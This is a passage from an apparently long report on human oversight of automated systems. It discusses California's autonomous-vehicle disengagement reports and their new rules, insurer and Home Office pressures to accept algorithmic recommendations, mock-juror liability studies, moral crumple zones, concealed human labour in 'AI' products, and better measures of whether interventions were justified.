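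Confidential reporting should also transfer well from aviation. Reviewers and programmers often know about faults that never appear in the logs, such as an agent that needs the same correction every week. An organisation could collect these reports through someone outside the reviewers' line of management, as NASA does for pilots. There is good evidence from aviation that protecting people who report faults increases reporting, but much weaker evidence on how far the reports reduce harm.

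Crew training suits teams such as those in hospitals, where a junior doctor may have to tell a consultant that they have both followed a wrong recommendation. It is less useful to a programmer who works alone with ten agents and has no colleagues to challenge or be challenged by. A second reviewer for a few irreversible actions may help that programmer more.

Nobody appears to have tested a line-stop system or protected reporting in a controlled trial with people who oversee AI. The wholesaler could run a simple trial by giving a random half of its teams an on-call colleague and planting the same false payments in every team's queue. If those teams called for help more often and stopped more of the false payments, lack of support had been part of the problem. If they called more often but still missed the false payments, the company would need to help its clerks recognise fraud.

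## Metrics, liability and publicity that discourage intervention

Even when the rules allow a person to intervene and their colleagues support it, doing so may harm them or their employer. It can worsen a published statistic, put a reviewer behind on a quota, help the other side in a lawsuit, or contradict an advertisement.

### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, companies testing autonomous vehicles in California had to report annually how many miles their cars drove autonomously, and when and why the autonomous mode disengaged. According to the California State Assembly, a disengagement occurred when the technology detected its own failure or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately.

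Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. In the 2019 figures, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with 13,219 and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise with 12,221. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles, with six disengagements, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that miles per disengagement was a poor guide to whether a car was ready for commercial use.

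A company could rise in the ranking by improving its software, but also by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet drives 100,000 miles and gets into 20 situations in which it would crash without help. The drivers take over in 18 of these, and 30 more times as a precaution, which gives 2,083 miles per disengagement. Their manager then urges them to take over less, and the next year, over the same distance, they take over in 14 of 20 such situations and only five times as a precaution, which gives 5,263 miles. The published figure is about two and a half times as high, but the software has not improved, and the drivers failed to take over in six dangerous situations instead of two.

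### What California counts now

The rules adopted in April 2026 ended disengagement reports. The California DMV says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, a broader definition than the Assembly's. Official documents disagree about what counted, so companies may well have counted differently too, which is another reason to distrust the ranking.

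Companies now report their total miles and three kinds of event. The first is a test driver taking over because of a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Companies had lobbied for this measure. It no longer penalises a driver's caution, but it may miss cases in which the software makes a bad decision without any malfunction. If the test driver in Tempe had braked in time, Uber could have argued that its software was working as designed. How much the new figure reveals will depend on how strictly the DMV interprets "degradation".

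Companies with testing permits must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. This gives companies an incentive to make their cars slower to brake, since that could reduce their counts. The reports must state what kind of object triggered the braking, which should help the DMV tell a necessary stop from a false alarm.

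The third kind of event is an immobilisation, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. The company must report how many minutes the car was stopped, what staff tried first, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. Recording the minutes is sensible because a company can't improve that figure by waiting longer to send someone. But a car that starts moving again after a remote assistant's advice doesn't count as immobilised, so these reports won't show how often assistants help.

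Companies with commercial permits never had to file disengagement reports, but they must now report miles, system failures and immobilisations.

### Quotas and one-sided explanations

A company's internal targets can discourage intervention more directly than a public ranking. In 2023, STAT News reported that NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the target applied to averages, an employee could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

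A speed target can have a similar effect even if it includes no measure of agreement. In 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna had threatened to fire Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed nurses' recommendations on whether to pay for treatment, for working too slowly. Day said she was taking the time to check the nurses' work. Cigna replied that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. A quota for people who review an AI's recommendations would create the same pressure, because agreeing is usually the fastest way to finish a case.

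Software design can add to this pressure. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what action officials should consider next. A campaign group obtained some of the training materials through information requests. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. If each explanation takes three minutes, an official who rejects 20 recommendations in a day loses an hour. According to the report, officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

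The Home Office disputes that IPIC pushes officials to agree with its recommendations. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that accepting one has no effect until a member of staff enters the action in another system. The ICO accepted this account, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold documents and did not test how officials behave. Even without a target for acceptances, officials could face pressure from a backlog. Privacy International has since complained to the ICO about the tool's lawfulness (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*).

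An explanation of a rejection can reveal a fault in the tool or an official's prejudice, and an explanation of an acceptance can reveal that nobody read the file. If asking for both every time is too slow, the software could pick decisions at random and ask for a reason after the official has decided. It would have to pick acceptances and rejections at the same rate, or rejecting would still mean more work on average.

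### How mock jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

A doctor who overrules an AI system may worry about defending the decision in court. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential American jurors would judge such a doctor. In its scenario, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment always harms the patient. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

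Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023. They also included German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The average ratings were:

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
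|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans rated the same dose 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised against it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. A doctor who rejected advice to give an unusual dose and gave the standard one was therefore judged more harshly than a doctor whose AI had recommended the standard dose.

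In 2023, the difference among Americans was only 0.42 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but the replication found a smaller incentive. The two studies used different survey panels, so the decrease may not reflect a real change in attitudes. The data also predate most of today's medical AI.

Radiology experiments have found that people are much more likely to side against a radiologist who missed something that the AI caught. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who were being sued. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too,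 and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often it wrongly gave an all-clear reduced the share siding with the patient from 50% to a third.

A later experiment used the same kind of case to test whether it matters when the radiologist sees the AI's answer. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had found no bleed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier study's version without AI, which suggests that judging the scan independently first may remove most of the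 penalty. However, two readings take longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra reading from that of deciding first.

In both radiology experiments, the doctor dismissed a correct alarm. Overruling an all-clear is legally much safer, because it usually leads only to another test. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore make doctors reluctant to dismiss alarms, but not to disagree with the AI in general. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the unnecessary follow-up tests then cause patients anxiety and discomfort.

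Participants in all these experiments answered alone, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims also settle before trial. The experiments didn't measure whether doctors overrule AI less often because of what they expect a jury to think.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system tends to take the blame for its failures. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they shield the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' mistakes, although a misleading display had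 contributed to the first and an abrupt handover from the automation to the second.

The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the test driver in 2020, although the NTSB had faulted both. But the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was not blamed only because she was the person closest to the crash.

Experiments give mixed support for Elish's claim. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a study in which 50 participants blamed an AI system more than its user for a harmful outcome. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome, at 68 on average against 38 for the user. This seems to contradict the idea of a moral crumple zone, although a court can't order an AI system to pay damages.

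In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where blame goes when people can no longer assign it to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to each divide the fault in two accident cases involving generative AI. About 36% gave some of it to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that deployed the AI, the user and the victim. In 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim.

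The range is wide because the result depends on how one calculates the shift. If people scale up everyone else's share, the user gets more blame without being singled out. The users also gave the AI instructions and were not employees assigned to oversee it. The study is good evidence that removing the AI from the list can leave people with more of the blame, but weaker evidence that the blame falls mainly on the nearest person.

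One objection to Elish is that overseers pay attention because they will be held responsible if they don't. This is partly true, although accountability helped students more clearly than airline pilots in the earlier experiments. The driver in Tempe was legally responsible for the car and looked away anyway. One case can't show whether responsibility helps on average, but this one shows that a company shouldn't rely on it to keep someone alert through a long, dull shift.

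Overseers can also lean towards approval if they expect more blame for a mistaken override than for a mistaken approval. It seems fairest to hold an overseer responsible for what they control, such as watching the road, and the company responsible for workloads, displays and supervision. A 2026 Colorado law takes a step in this direction. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions, it divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed.

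### Selling autonomy and hiding the people

A company that promises customers a fully automatic product has a reason to hide the people who help run it. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. Nate claimed that its AI could complete purchases on other companies' websites. Prosecutors allege that its automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors, many of them in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand.

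In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the restaurant technology company Presto had misled investors about its AI for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated human order-taking, but most orders needed human intervention.

Presto deceived investors by telling them that nobody needed to correct orders, though its staff may have been doing so quite competently. The deception also creates a practical problem, because a restaurant that doesn't know about the staff can't ask how they are trained or what happens when too few of them are working.

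When a company openly describes its remote assistance for driverless cars, outsiders know that the assistance exists, though they may reasonably object to it. Waymo, for example, publishes roughly how many assistants are on duty and what they may do.

Openness about human help can still bring bad publicity. *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* describes how the company had to explain that its assistants do not drive the cars. Senator Edward J. Markey's office argues in the report on his inquiry that frequent human help undermines companies' claims about autonomy. A company that published a high number of requests for help could therefore expect critics to use it as evidence that its cars weren't really autonomous, even if the requests were precautionary.

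The best argument for withholding a raw count of requests for help is that it can make the fleet that needs less correction look worse. Suppose one fleet asks for help 1,000 times and people change the car's plan in 20 cases, while another asks 100 times and people change it in 40. If the public saw only the number of requests, the first company would have a reason to make its cars ask less, even though they needed half as many corrections.

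But the inquiry also asked for the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's driving plan, which would have corrected much of this problem. Aurora replied only that the frequency of assistance "varies" and that it was confident in its approach. Waymo told the senator that the number of requests was "not material", but said it keeps detailed records of them. The risk that a count will mislead people doesn't justify withholding the figures that would put it in context.

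### Measuring whether an intervention was right

A better set of measures would separate good interventions from unnecessary ones and also count the times when someone should have intervened but didn't. Each measure can be manipulated, so an organisation needs several of them:

| Measure | How to obtain it | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified interventions | Independent reviewers examine a random sample | Describe every intervention as necessary |
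| Unjustified interventions | The same reviewers examine the same sample | Discourage people from acting on reasonable suspicions |
| Missed interventions | Reviewers examine accidents, near-misses and a sample of uneventful operation | Review only easy periods |
| Response time | Software records the time from a request to an answer, including the slowest answers | Answer quickly without looking |
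| Results on planted tests | Compare the number of errors caught with the number planted | Plant only obvious errors |

In the invented fleet, the drivers' catch rate fell from 90% to 70% after their manager urged them to take over less, while the share of takeovers that were necessary rose from 38% to 74%. If a missed danger is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary takeover, the total harm rose from 230 units to 605. Miles per disengagement improved even though the fleet became much more dangerous.

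Reviewers should judge an intervention by what the person could have known at the time. A driver who brakes for a child running towards the road has made the right decision even if the child stops at the kerb. If reviewers fault interventions that turn out to be unnecessary, people will learn to wait until they are certain, which may be too late.

Simulation can help with this judgment by estimating what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 18 actual collisions and other contacts from the company's driving in Arizona, and 29 more that its simulations predicted would have happened if a test driver had not intervened. The simulated cases depend on Waymo's assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, so an outside reviewer would need to check those assumptions. The cases are still much more informative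 than a total that counts a prevented collision the same as a driver's momentary doubt.

Reported response times should show how long answers take on bad days. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars at dark traffic lights sent far more requests for confirmation than usual. Answers slowed, and cars waited in the road. A yearly average would barely reflect those few hours, when the public most needed to know how long an answer took.

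Organisations also have to decide who sees the results. Aurora links every recorded assistance session to the person who handled it, so it could calculate most of these measures for each assistant. The figures would help identify assistants who need more training or a better display. But if managers also use them to set pay, assistants will have a reason to avoid difficult cases and argue about what counts as a mistake. That would conflict with a just culture, so the organisation should instead judge its managers on whether the whole team misses fewer dangers.
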